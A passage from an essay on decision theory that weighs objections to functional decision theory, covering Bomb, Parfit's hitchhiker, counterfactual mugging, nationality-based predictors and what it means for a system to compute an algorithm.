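Many people who treat beliefs as probabilities think nobody should be completely certain of anything about the physical world. The bomb might be a dud, or the agent might be hallucinating. If she is never certain, Guaranteed Payoffs never applies to her.

MacAskill gives two answers. On some accounts of evidence, an agent gives probability 1 to whatever her evidence includes, and that could include the bomb in front of her. He also says that a similar principle could require only approximate certainty. He doesn't spell this out, but the agent could have good reason to take Right even if she were almost sure that the bomb was a dud. If burning to death is again as bad for her as losing $10 million, Left is worse on average whenever she thinks, after looking, that the chance of a live bomb is above 1 in 100,000.

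An approximate principle is hard to state, though. Someone who is 99.99% sure that her lottery ticket is worthless shouldn't throw it away if the prize is big enough. The obvious fix is to tell agents to maximise expected utility using the probabilities they have after looking. But CDT and EDT agents do this and FDT agents refuse to, so a defender of FDT has no reason to accept it. The original principle is more persuasive because it doesn't seem to depend on any view about which probabilities to use.

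Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, doubts that even the original is neutral. An agent who is certain of everything is also certain of what she will do. If she knows that she will take Right, she knows that she won't take Left, and the theories disagree about what would happen if she did. A CDT agent supposes that the bomb would still be there, while an FDT agent supposes that the box would probably be empty. This is a fair point about the wording of the principle, but it doesn't justify FDT's advice to take Left. The predictor is fallible, so an agent who sees the bomb can still take Left, and she will burn if she does.

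### Paying the driver and cutting off a leg

Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver, as several of MacAskill's commenters point out. Once the passenger reaches the city, she is certain that she is safe, that paying would cost her $1,000, and that keeping the money would cost her nothing, so the principle requires her to keep it. It also requires an agent who can see that both boxes are full to take both, and Schwarz defends two-boxing in that case because it guarantees the agent another $1,000.

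So anyone who thinks the passenger should pay has to reject or restrict the principle, unless they assume she minds breaking her promise more than losing $1,000. MacAskill can still say that it is good to be someone who pays, even though paying is a mistake.

The commenters also give examples from public life. An innocent suspect would do best to say that she is innocent. But if she stays silent only when she is guilty, her silence will reveal her guilt, so she may prefer never to answer. A country gains nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack, yet its threat to do so deters nobody unless it would follow through. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) adds employers, who hire only people they expect to work hard once hired. Most of these examples are weaker than the driver case, because suspects and employees usually have a future reputation to protect. MacAskill removes this complication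 from Bomb by making the agent the last person alive.

One could restrict the principle so that it allows paying the driver but still forbids taking the bomb. Perhaps an agent may accept a sure loss if her willingness to accept it put her in her present, better position. The passenger is alive because she is someone who would pay, whereas the agent who sees a bomb has gained nothing from her willingness to take Left. This compromise fits many people's reactions to the two cases.

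Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who defends the mainstream view in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case that poses a problem for the compromise. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and it wakes her only if it predicts that she would. She wakes, and thirty years later she has to decide whether to do it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be crazy for her to cut off her leg to make waking more likely when she is already awake.

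The payoffs have the same structure as the hitchhiker's, so the same break-even formula applies. If the leg is worth a tenth as much as waking, FDT recommends cutting it off as long as the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time. With a 99.9% accurate predictor, an FDT agent cuts off her leg unless keeping it is worth nearly as much to her as waking.

Someone who accepts the compromise also has to cut off her leg, because she would not have been woken if she had been unwilling to do it. She could say that she promised the driver something and promised the predictor nothing. But then her reason to pay the driver would be the promise, and the driver case would no longer support FDT. A defender of FDT can reply that the agent has had thirty years of life she would otherwise have missed. That makes the policy attractive, but carrying it out gives her no further benefit.

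Some defenders complain that "for no benefit" is a loaded description, since the agent does better overall by being disposed to act this way. Bentham's Bulldog answers that when she acts, she knows her act will bring no benefit. He draws the same conclusion about Bomb, and adds that it doesn't matter how rare the situation is. This argument relies on people sharing his reaction to the cases. Most seem to, but at least one of MacAskill's commenters says his intuition is to take the box with the bomb.

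### The gambler who lost

Demski rejects Guaranteed Payoffs. He thinks we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, these include the predictor's error rate of 1 in 10^24, so someone who would take Left will almost certainly find the box empty. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares MacAskill to someone who calls airline passengers morons because their plane crashed.

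But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew how things would turn out, and they can't take their choices back. The agent in Bomb, who sees the bomb before she chooses, is more like a gambler who has seen the dice fall and may still withdraw his stake. A critic could agree that she should take Left if she had to choose while it was closed and there was no note, because the risk would be far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. The critic objects only to her taking Left when she can see the bomb.

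In Vaniver's example, a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. If she loses, she can pay or back out. If she wins, the predictor pays only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while an agent who would back out neither wins nor loses anything.

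Guaranteed Payoffs tells the loser of the toss to back out, so its followers can't profit from a bet that anyone would want to make. Vaniver concludes that the principle stops an agent from cooperating with herself across different outcomes. But unlike the passenger, the loser has gained nothing from her willingness to pay, so the compromise that allows paying the driver doesn't allow paying here. A critic can say that she should have signed a contract before the toss if she could, and that without one she has no reason to pay.

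One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also gives little weight to earlier resolutions. We may resolve today to wash the dishes tomorrow, but tomorrow we still have to decide whether to wash them. The commenter thinks our past selves can only make recommendations, which we can ignore just as we can ignore other people's.

#### Where does the problem begin?

Demski concedes that MacAskill describes Bomb from the viewpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, and that judging her choice by earlier probabilities could look like changing the problem. He defends using them by demanding a construction, a definite way of putting agents into the situation. If the description mentions a predictor who could have left the box empty, he thinks we are entitled to count that possibility.

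He makes the idea more precise by treating a decision problem as a game with one player. The game is a tree of possible events, some settled by chance and others by the player, and a strategy says what she would do at each point she might reach. In Bomb, the strategy with the highest average payoff, judged from the start, includes taking Left if she sees a bomb. Game theorists often also require a strategy to be the best from each later point, a condition that Demski calls subgame-optimality. Taking Left fails this condition because Right is better once she sees the bomb. UDT, as Demski describes it, drops the condition.

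This describes the disagreement clearly, but it gives a critic no reason to drop the condition. A CDT agent can accept Demski's whole account of how she came to be looking at a bomb, including every probability in it, and still take Right, because knowing that history doesn't commit her to choosing as if she were still at the beginning. Armstrong, who defends a version of FDT, says that critics judge the branch while defenders judge the policy. He doubts that the word "rational" can settle the matter, and he sees the disagreement as an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour commitments that no longer benefit the person who made them.

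The appeal to rarity also doesn't apply to the severed leg. Someone who would cut off her leg can expect to wake up and have to do it, whereas someone who would take the bomb can expect never to see one. Cutting still meets Demski's criterion, because it gives the highest average outcome as judged from the start. He would have to defend that criterion directly, without the comparison to an unlucky gambler.

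Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to believe that the correct theory would put an agent in conflict with her later self. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay agrees that a theory without such conflicts would be more elegant, but calls it wishful thinking to assume that the true theory must avoid them.

### MacAskill's sandwiches

MacAskill also tries to show that Demski's criterion gives bad advice when there is no predictor. Suppose an agent is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. She used to think she preferred avocado, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado has the higher expected utility by her earlier probabilities, so a theory that uses those probabilities must recommend it, even though she should obviously have the hummus.

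Demski answers that UDT compares policies, and one of her policies is to taste both and choose whichever she likes better. Suppose she initially thought that there was a 70% chance she would prefer avocado, and that getting the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0:

| Policy | If she prefers avocado | If she prefers hummus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
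| Always choose hummus | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Choose whichever she prefers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third policy is best by her earlier probabilities, and under it she chooses hummus now that she prefers it. MacAskill's example therefore fails. It would work only against someone who ignored what she had learned, but a UDT agent uses that information to decide which part of her policy to carry out.

In simple cases like this one, the value of a policy f is

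```
EU(f) = Σ P(o) · u(o, f(o))
```

where o is an observation she might make, P(o) is its probability, and u(o, f(o)) is the utility she can expect if she makes that observation and does what f assigns to it. Each observation has its own term, and changing what she would do after one observation leaves the other terms alone. She gets the best total by doing what is best after each observation, which is just what an agent who updates on her evidence does.

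This separation does not hold when a predictor is involved. In Bomb*, the probability that the agent sees a bomb depends on what she would do if she saw one. In Vaniver's bet, her payoff if she wins depends on what she would do if she lost. The best policy can require an agent to choose what she knows is worse only in cases of this kind.

This answer doesn't address MacAskill's second complaint. He finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention Demski's criterion in their paper, if FDT is supposed to maximise it. Demski replies that they concentrated on the harder problems about logic, where the earlier probabilities become unclear, and that UDT illustrates the idea better. A critic can accept that UDT has a clear standard of success and still ask why anyone who has seen the bomb should care about that standard.

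### Have the critics dropped the dependence?

A different reply is that the agent isn't certain, because she may be the predictor's simulation. If that is right, the second premise is false and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, the defence from August 2025, goes further and argues that critics stipulate that the agent and the predictor's simulation share a decision procedure, then forget this when they judge her choice. Since knowing that she was real would break the dependence between her choice and the simulation's, she has to treat her decision as made both in the simulation and in reality.

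Bentham's Bulldog has two objections. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows she is conscious, so she knows she isn't the simulation. A commenter on his essay answers that if she could notice such a difference, it would influence her decisions, and the simulation would then predict them poorly. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would have to be conscious too.

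Neither answer is decisive. An unconscious program might go through the same steps as the agent, including "I am conscious, so I must be real", and arrive at the same choice. The program would be wrong about itself but still predict her correctly. An accurate forecast requires the two to reach the same decision, but it doesn't require the real agent to doubt that she is real. Philosophers of mind dispute whether an unconscious program could reason like this, and it would be odd if the right choice in Bomb depended on the answer.

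The charge that critics drop the dependence has a similar weakness. MacAskill stipulates that the forecast and the choice fail to match only once in 10^24 cases. If a real agent sees a bomb and takes Left, hers is one of those cases, and we can consistently describe it and ask what she should do. The August 2025 defence mentions the possibility of a mistake in brackets and sets it aside because its probability is close to zero. But that was its probability before she saw anything. If she is real, has seen the bomb and is going to take Left, the predictor has certainly made a mistake.

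The defence succeeds against a critic who asks what the agent should do while assuming, but not stipulating, that she can tell she is real. In that version she is uncertain whether she is real, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. But in the version where the predictor studies her brain, she doesn't have this uncertainty, and FDT still recommends Left.

### Agents who care only about themselves

The second objection from Bentham's Bulldog is that the agent may be selfish, as decision theorists usually allow. If she is the simulation and cares only about herself, she has no reason to save $100 for someone outside it. One of MacAskill's commenters imagined such an agent, who takes Right. Someone who cares only about the person she is now has no reason to burn for the agent she might have been.

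UDT can't represent her selfishness because it ranks whole histories of the world. To represent it, UDT would have to rank centred histories, which also specify which person is "me".

Another commenter proposed a way round this. After seeing the bomb, a selfish agent could adopt UDT with a new utility function that counts only people who failed to bind themselves beforehand and then saw a bomb. This function doesn't need a pointer, and a UDT agent who had it would take Right. The first commenter agreed, but said that the agent would no longer be selfish in the original sense. She would care about everyone who met that description, which is a rather alien concern, and she might reasonably want a long time to think before committing to it. A human being also couldn't easily make such a commitment binding.

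Defenders of FDT can also reject the selfishness. One person who replied to Bentham's Bulldog says that if he turned out to be in a simulation, he would also want the version of himself outside it to be happy. He thinks that selfishness about copies causes trouble for every decision theory, and gives an example. Someone makes a copy of you, then asks one of the two either to take one scoop of ice cream or to give two scoops to the other. Before the copying, you have an even chance of being either person, so taking is worth half a scoop to you on average and giving is worth a whole scoop. You therefore want the chooser to give. But if you turn out to be the chooser and follow CDT, you take the scoop.

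The example shows that selfish agents can want to bind their later selves even when nobody predicts anything, but it doesn't show that they are irrational. When you learn which person you are, you learn whose ice cream you care about, so it isn't surprising that your wants change. The reply from selfishness therefore still works for humans, who plausibly care about themselves in this way, but not for AI systems designed without such values.

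### Which probabilities should count?

Demski's criterion requires a prior, a set of earlier probabilities. Counterfactual mugging, the earlier illustration of UDT, is a good test of which prior to use, because the agent gets nothing in return for her money. In the version that the August 2025 defence quotes, Omega asks her for $100 after a coin lands tails, and would have given her $10,000 after heads if he had predicted that she would pay.

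With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, as before. More generally, if she thinks that heads has probability h, paying is the better policy when

```
10,000h > 100(1 − h)
h > 1/101
```

So she only needs to think that heads had at least about a 1% chance, not that the coin was fair. After tails, she knows heads didn't happen, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her $100.

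The August 2025 defence denies that she knows this. If Omega predicts by simulation, a simulated agent hears that the coin landed tails when it really landed heads, so on hearing "tails" she still has an even chance of being in the heads case. This would make the problem the same as the earlier one with two identical rooms, where taking the box is also worth $4,950. That is a good reason to pay if she cares about the person outside the simulation. The argument does not apply if Omega can predict her without simulating her, but under UDT she should pay in that case too.

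Here the description of the problem supplies the prior, but the agent has to decide how far back in time to judge her choice from. Suppose she watched the coin land tails yesterday, before she had heard of Omega, and he explains his rule to her today. Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays in this situation, but by last night she knew the coin had landed tails and paying could only lose her money, so she would have wanted to be someone who refuses.

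A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests imagining a commitment made at any time before the agent learned that she would face the problem. This works well for the termite letter, where she can commit at any time before the letter arrives, even if the termites are already in the house. In the example of yesterday's toss, both times come before she learns of the problem, but they lead to opposite answers.

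If the agent evaluates paying from an even earlier point, she has to consider other possibilities. Before she had heard of Omega, she might have thought it equally likely that she would meet another predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If so, the possible rewards cancel out and paying just loses her $100. The description of counterfactual mugging rules out such a predictor, but outside thought experiments nobody tells an agent which possibilities to include.

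#### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The choice of prior matters even more if Omega uses mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose he picks a distant digit of pi that the agent has never worked out. If it is odd, he asks her for $100. If it is even, he gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had it been odd. Until she knows the digit, she has no reason to think either odd or even more likely, so the policy of paying again seems to be worth $4,950. Then Omega shows her a calculation that proves the digit is odd, and asks for the money.

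Unlike a coin that landed tails but could have landed heads, an odd digit of pi could never have been even, so there is no possible history in which she receives the $10,000. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, and by that standard paying was worth −$100 from the start. To conclude that she should pay, a defender of UDT needs a prior that leaves her ignorant of the digit but still lets her do enough arithmetic to see that half of $10,000 is more than half of $100.

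The best argument for paying is that she may receive many such offers. If Omega uses a different digit each time, and about half the digits are even, people who always pay will average about $4,950 per offer, just as they would with coins. This is a good reason to adopt the policy before she knows any of the digits. It is less clear why it should persuade someone who receives a single offer and has seen the proof, or someone who memorised that digit at school years before the offer.

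Defenders of these theories don't all agree about the case. The essay on commitment theory counts it as an advantage of its approach that it handles a deterministic coin better than "naive FDT", the version its author thinks many people have in mind. The essay also uses the coin case against theories that assess an agent's dispositions by what she now knows. Once she has learned the result, these theories give the other outcome no weight, because it was never possible.

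One of his commenters suggests that if we set aside much more of what we have learned, we might lose our reasons for thinking that our own values are common in the universe, and so have to give more weight to other values when deciding what to aim for. The author replies that if we set everything aside, we wouldn't know what kind of universe we were in either, and that it makes little sense to forget our own civilisation while remembering what its physicists discovered. He mentions an attempt by Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) to let agents keep some of what they learn, so that they aren't stuck with commitments their past selves would have made in ignorance, but doubts that it works.

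## When does a prediction depend on your decision procedure?

In the cases so far, an FDT agent gives up money or safety because she thinks the prediction depends on her decision function. That is plausible if the predictor simulated her or studied how she reasons, but people often predict each other without doing either. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives three examples. In one, the predictor knows only the agent's nationality, and Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. In another, the predictor knows how the agent has acted in the past. In the third, the predictor has painted the $1,000 box green, the agent's favourite colour, and expects her to find it hard to leave behind.

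MacAskill argues that none of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it. An FDT agent should therefore treat their success as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, and take both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and a predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. If he is right, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. He adds that the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

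The example of past behaviour is the weakest of the three. A forecast can depend on the agent's decision function even if the predictor doesn't compute anything, just as the scribe's note depends on the calculator's sum. Suppose the agent faced the same problem last month with the same beliefs and decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent doesn't imagine her function giving different outputs on different days for the same input. When she supposes that it outputs "one-box" today, she should also suppose that it did last month, and that the predictor saw this. The link is weaker if she has changed how she makes decisions since then, or if the predictor has only seen her choose between restaurants.

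The green paint is different, because the forecast depends on the agent's taste in colours. If she resists the green box, the predictor was wrong about her. If she knows why the box is green, she can infer that the predictor expected her to take it and left the other box empty. CDT, EDT and FDT agents would then all take both boxes.

Several commenters on MacAskill's essay make a similar point about nationality. An English agent who knows the predictor's rule has no chance of finding the million, so one-boxing gives her no evidence that it is there. A Scottish agent who knows the rule is sure that the million is there and may as well take the $1,000 too. So EDT also recommends two-boxing, and the example can only separate EDT from FDT if the agent doesn't know her nationality or doesn't know the rule.

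### A predictor who is right 60% of the time

Suppose an adopted agent doesn't know whether her birth parents were Scottish or English, and thinks the two equally likely. For whatever reason, 60% of people with Scottish parents one-box and 60% of people with English parents two-box. The predictor looks up the agent's parents and fills box B if they were Scottish. If the two groups are the same size, the predictor is right about 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers.

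For an EDT agent, one-boxing is evidence that her parents were Scottish. Her sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000
- two-boxing: 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000

So she one-boxes. A CDT agent thinks the box is 50% likely to be full whatever she does, so she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

An FDT agent's choice depends on how much of the correlation between her choice and the prediction comes from the predictor modeling her reasoning. Suppose the predictor also has a rough model of how the agent reasons that is also right 60% of the time. The predictor uses this model with probability s and otherwise looks up the agent's parents. When the agent supposes that her function outputs something different, the forecast changes only if the predictor used the model. The chance of a full box is therefore 0.5 + 0.1s if her function outputs "one-box"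 and 0.5 − 0.1s if it outputs "two-box".

| Chance that the predictor uses the model (s) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two-boxes |
| 0.5% | $500,500 | $500,500 | Either |
| 50% | $550,000 | $451,000 | One-boxes |
| 100% | $600,000 | $401,000 | One-boxes |

FDT matches CDT if none of the correlation between the prediction and her choice is due to her reasoning, and EDT if all of it is. For nearly all proportions in between, FDT recommends the same choice as EDT, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000.

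The same calculation applies if the agent doesn't know which method the predictor uses, with s as her confidence that it is the model. This matters for MacAskill's objection because Yudkowsky and Soares introduce Newcomb's problem by giving the predictor a 99% track record without saying how the predictor achieves it. Only later do they assume that the predictor built some representation of the agent. With that track record, one-boxing is better whenever s × 0.98 is more than 0.001, so the agent needs only about 0.1% confidence that the predictor modelled her reasoning. An FDT agent who knows only the track record should therefore one-box.

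So FDT recommends two-boxing less often than MacAskill suggests, but it still does so when the agent knows that the predictor ignores her reasoning. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers a predictor who checks for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. If the predictor is right 99.9% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxers average $999,000 and two-boxers average $2,000. FDT still recommends two-boxing. Anyone who one-boxes in the original problem because one-boxers end up rich has the same reason to one-box here. A defender of FDT therefore can't rely on one-boxers' higher average winnings, and has to argue that the choice should turn on whether the prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

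### Do other people's choices depend on yours?

Demski has some sympathy with MacAskill's objection. He agrees that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing too often, and mentions simple formal models in which agents with FDT-like rules do badly because they can simulate the predictor. He would rather use such cases to test a future theory of dependence than give up on FDT.

But he also thinks two-boxing may be right when the predictor's methods are as crude as those in MacAskill's example. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on her decision function. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, so some problems may well be evidential but not functional. Vaniver says the agent should one-box if the predictor uses features she can control by her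 decision, and two-box if it uses something like her nationality. Another commenter asks how easily the agent could make the predictor wrong. If the predictor expects Scots to one-box, a Scot can make it wrong by two-boxing, but a predictor that simulates her accurately would already have predicted that choice.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it won't persuade a two-boxer, who thinks she has no more control today over yesterday's simulation than over her nationality.

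In his other reply, Demski suggests that a group-based forecast might depend on the agent's reasoning after all. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that is connected with why they two-box, and the agent is one of them. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, theirs might have too. Demski points out that a change in this 10% may not be enough to change the forecast.

Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots if and only if most Scots one-box. If 45% of them do so now and the fairy-tale readers switched to one-boxing, the figure would rise to 55% and the box would be full. If only 30% do so now, it would rise to 40% and the box would stay empty. An agent who has no idea what the other Scots do might treat every possible share of one-boxers among them as equally likely. The readers would then have about an 11% chance of tipping the majority, which is worth about $111,000 to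 her, far more than the $1,000 she would give up. In a country of five million people, about 5,000 who reason as she does would be enough to justify giving up the $1,000. If nobody else reasons that way, one-boxing adds only about 20 cents to the expected value of her box, and she should two-box.

Someone deciding whether to vote can reason the same way, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. But the argument works only if the others share the agent's reasoning as well as her tendency. If the fairy tale just gives its readers a habit of grabbing money, it works like the smoking lesion, and an agent who thinks the problem through has no reason to suppose that the other readers would choose as she does.

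Armstrong considers what happens if Scots one-box because they follow something like FDT. He thinks a Scot who realises that the predictor looks only at nationality should two-box and collect $1,001,000. That is right if the predictor fills the box for every Scot, whatever Scots do. But if the predictor relies on how Scots chose last year, and those Scots used the same decision function on the same information, then a function that outputs "two-box" today would also have done so last year. The predictor would have learned to leave their boxes empty. So an FDT agent needs to know how the predictor formed her belief about Scots.

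### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT draws an arbitrary line between correlations and predictions. Imagine a physical process, like the lesion, that makes people more likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone examines the process, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend one-boxing in this case because a person is now making a prediction. He objects that it shouldn't matter whether the influence passes through a person. That person's understanding of what she is doing could also vary by degrees, and FDT would have to change its advice at some point along that range.

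Vaniver denies that FDT changes its advice when the person arrives. Whether or not the person is there, the process influences the agent's decision but doesn't depend on it, so an FDT agent two-boxes either way. The person who examines the process is like the predictor who checks for a gene.

This reply doesn't cover MacAskill's second series of cases, in which the physical process itself becomes more complicated, one small change at a time, until it amounts to a full predictor reasoning about the agent. At some point, a tiny change must switch functional decision theory's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

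Demski and Vaniver answer that any theory that maximises expected utility has sharp switches. A traveller who wants the cheaper of two similar hotels will change her booking if a one-penny price change makes the other hotel cheaper. CDT has sharp switches too. Suppose a coin determines whether the agent's act affects the contents of the box or is merely correlated with them. Making the coin slightly more biased can change what CDT recommends, even if the overall correlation stays the same.

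This is a good answer if the strength of the dependence changes gradually. Let d be how much likelier a full box is if the agent's function outputs "one-box" than if it outputs "two-box". The advantage of one-boxing is then

```
1,000,000 × d − 1,000
```

If a predictor models the agent and is right 99% of the time, d is 0.98. As d rises from 0 to 0.98, the advantage of one-boxing rises steadily from −$1,000 to $979,000. An FDT agent switches to one-boxing at d = 0.001, where both choices are equally good, so switching slightly too early or too late costs her almost nothing.

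But if a process either computes the agent's function or doesn't, adding one more wire could raise d from 0 to 0.98, and the advantage of one-boxing would jump by $980,000. There is no such jump in the traveller's case. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent, or some randomness in her behaviour, weakens the dependence without eliminating it. This covers a system that computes the right function and sometimes makes mistakes, but not one that computes an only partly similar function, such as a model that leaves out half of the agent's beliefs.

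Her uncertainty could smooth out the jump. If she assigns probability q to the process computing her function, then d is 0.98q, which increases gradually as her confidence grows. But this assumes that there is a fact about what the process computes.

### Two calculators

MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs, independent of how we interpret its inputs and outputs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign marks positive numbers there, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. Its circuits are the same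 either way. He thinks FDT would therefore tell an agent to one-box on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and to two-box on another.

The calculator example doesn't support this last step. On either interpretation, the foreign calculator has to work out the sum, so both displays depend on the same addition. One of MacAskill's commenters imagines a simulation that announces its decision in French. The language makes no difference as long as the predictor fills the box after "une boîte" and leaves it empty after "deux boîtes". The simulation could also always announce the opposite of the agent's choice, provided the predictor knew to reverse it. FDT needs the forecast to vary with the output of the agent's decision function, and a change of notation doesn't affect whether it does.

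MacAskill raises a more serious worry about accounts of physical computation. He says most of them rely on a mapping between a system's physical states and the states of an algorithm, and that many different mappings are usually available. For example, if we label a cooling kettle's states at 90, 80 and 70 degrees "2 + 2", "adding" and "4", we can claim that the kettle has computed a sum. In MacAskill's own example, part of the US economy happens to match the agent's decision algorithm. When an FDT agent supposes that her algorithm has a different output, she must also suppose that the economy behaves differently, which could matter far more than the contents of the boxes.

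A stricter account would require the mapping to work for inputs that the system never received. The kettle fails this test with only three labels, because they don't cover any other sum. A table could pair every starting temperature with a sum and every final temperature with the answer, but whoever made it would have to do all the additions herself. The foreign calculator needs only the rule of reversing the sign, which works even for sums that nobody has tried. So if an account requires a short mapping, fixed in advance, the calculator passes and the kettle fails. Some cases would be borderline, since shortness is a matter of degree, but a simulation built to reproduce the agent's choices would clearly pass. If part of the economy also passed, it would be a real copy of the agent's decision procedure, like the second calculator on the far side of the globe.

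Demski agrees that an account fails if it implies that everything runs every algorithm, and he considers this problem one of the main obstacles to a satisfying theory. But he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on which computations occur in it. This reply will appeal only to people who share his view of the mind. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are.

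Even with a good account of computation, an agent would have to find out which things in her surroundings depend on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and MacAskill says that without a solution the theory is just a promissory note. Demski replies that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Because their choices always match, the robot might easily infer that it controls the other player, and find it harder to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski concedes that ordinary tests for causes would give this result only by accident, because nobody designed them for such cases. CDT is also in a better position than his comparison suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Pearl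 has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

### Armstrong's pragmatic version

In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, Armstrong doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. His agent looks for a way of translating between her own decision process and something else in the world, and makes use of it if she can. She follows four steps:

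1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility. This act is her default.
2. She searches for translations that probably hold between her decision process and other processes.
3. For each translation, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. She allows for the chance that the translation is wrong and the other process ignores her.
4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats the default, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

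Armstrong calls such a translation an isomorphism. It relabels inputs and outputs in a way that can be undone. If φ is the relabelling, a process g is isomorphic to the agent's process f when

```
g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹
```

Reading from right to left, we translate g's input into f's terms, apply f, and translate the answer back. For the two calculators, φ leaves the input sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the answer. Armstrong therefore counts the calculators as equivalent without deciding what the foreign minus sign means.

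The agent must also be able to exploit the translation, which means knowing how a change in her policy would affect the world and her own utility. Armstrong uses this condition to dismiss the US economy, since nobody has proposed a plausible, exploitable translation between it and a brain. The agent must also be able to carry out the policy. A hitchhiker who can't simply appear trustworthy may still be able to make himself willing to pay by concentrating on his gratitude to the driver.

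A translation can be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may react alike to a low offer but differ in every other way, and that one similarity is enough for someone deciding whether to make a low offer. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent only needs to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect. Armstrong also cites research on games between computer programs that can read each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version, programs cooperated only if their code was identical, but later researchers designed programs that could cooperate even when their code differed.

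Taken literally, the fourth step gives the wrong result in Newcomb's problem. An agent who expects to one-box thinks box B is 99% likely to be full, so CDT values two-boxing at $991,000. One-boxing is worth only $990,000 even if the translation certainly holds, so she falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. Armstrong plainly wants her to one-box, and the rule gives that result if she evaluates her default the same way as the alternatives, by asking what the predictor's simulation would have done if she had two-boxed.

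Armstrong agrees with MacAskill that the advice changes along a series of predictors, and thinks it can change more than once. His agent two-boxes if the predictor uses nationality and one-boxes if it runs a simulation. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality, which earns her $1,001,000, though the predictor is then no longer reliable about her. As an intermediate case, Armstrong considers a person with a good instinct for what people will do. He thinks the agent should usually two-box, and that this person will usually predict it. But if a prediction of one-boxing would have been even 0.1 percentage points more likely had her reasoning led her to one-box, she would do better to leave the $1,000.

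Partial translations are also easy to find. Suppose the agent one-boxes while a nearby traffic light is green. Pairing "one-box" with green and "two-box" with red gives a perfect translation for that one choice. The light differs from a simulation because it would still have been green if she had two-boxed. Armstrong proposes to rule out coincidences by testing the two processes on many inputs and looking for one on which they disagree, which would soon rule out the traffic light.

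The gene is harder to rule out, since it matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Armstrong rejects it because we never see anyone's gene change with her decision, but that reason would also rule out yesterday's forecast, which we never see change with today's decision.

He also suggests randomised trials, which could distinguish a predictor who reads genes from one who runs simulations. Researchers could pick half of a group at random and persuade them to one-box before the predictor examines anyone. A predictor who reads genes would forecast the same rate of one-boxing for both halves, on average, while one who runs simulations would expect more one-boxing from the persuaded half. A CDT agent can accept this result and still two-box, since she already agrees that a commitment made before the forecast can change it.

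## What would be true if your algorithm gave a different answer?

An agent who knows that the predictor ran her decision function still has to work out what the predictor would have forecast if the function had given a different output. But the function can't give a different output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything but 7336. To evaluate an option she won't take, an FDT agent therefore has to suppose something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

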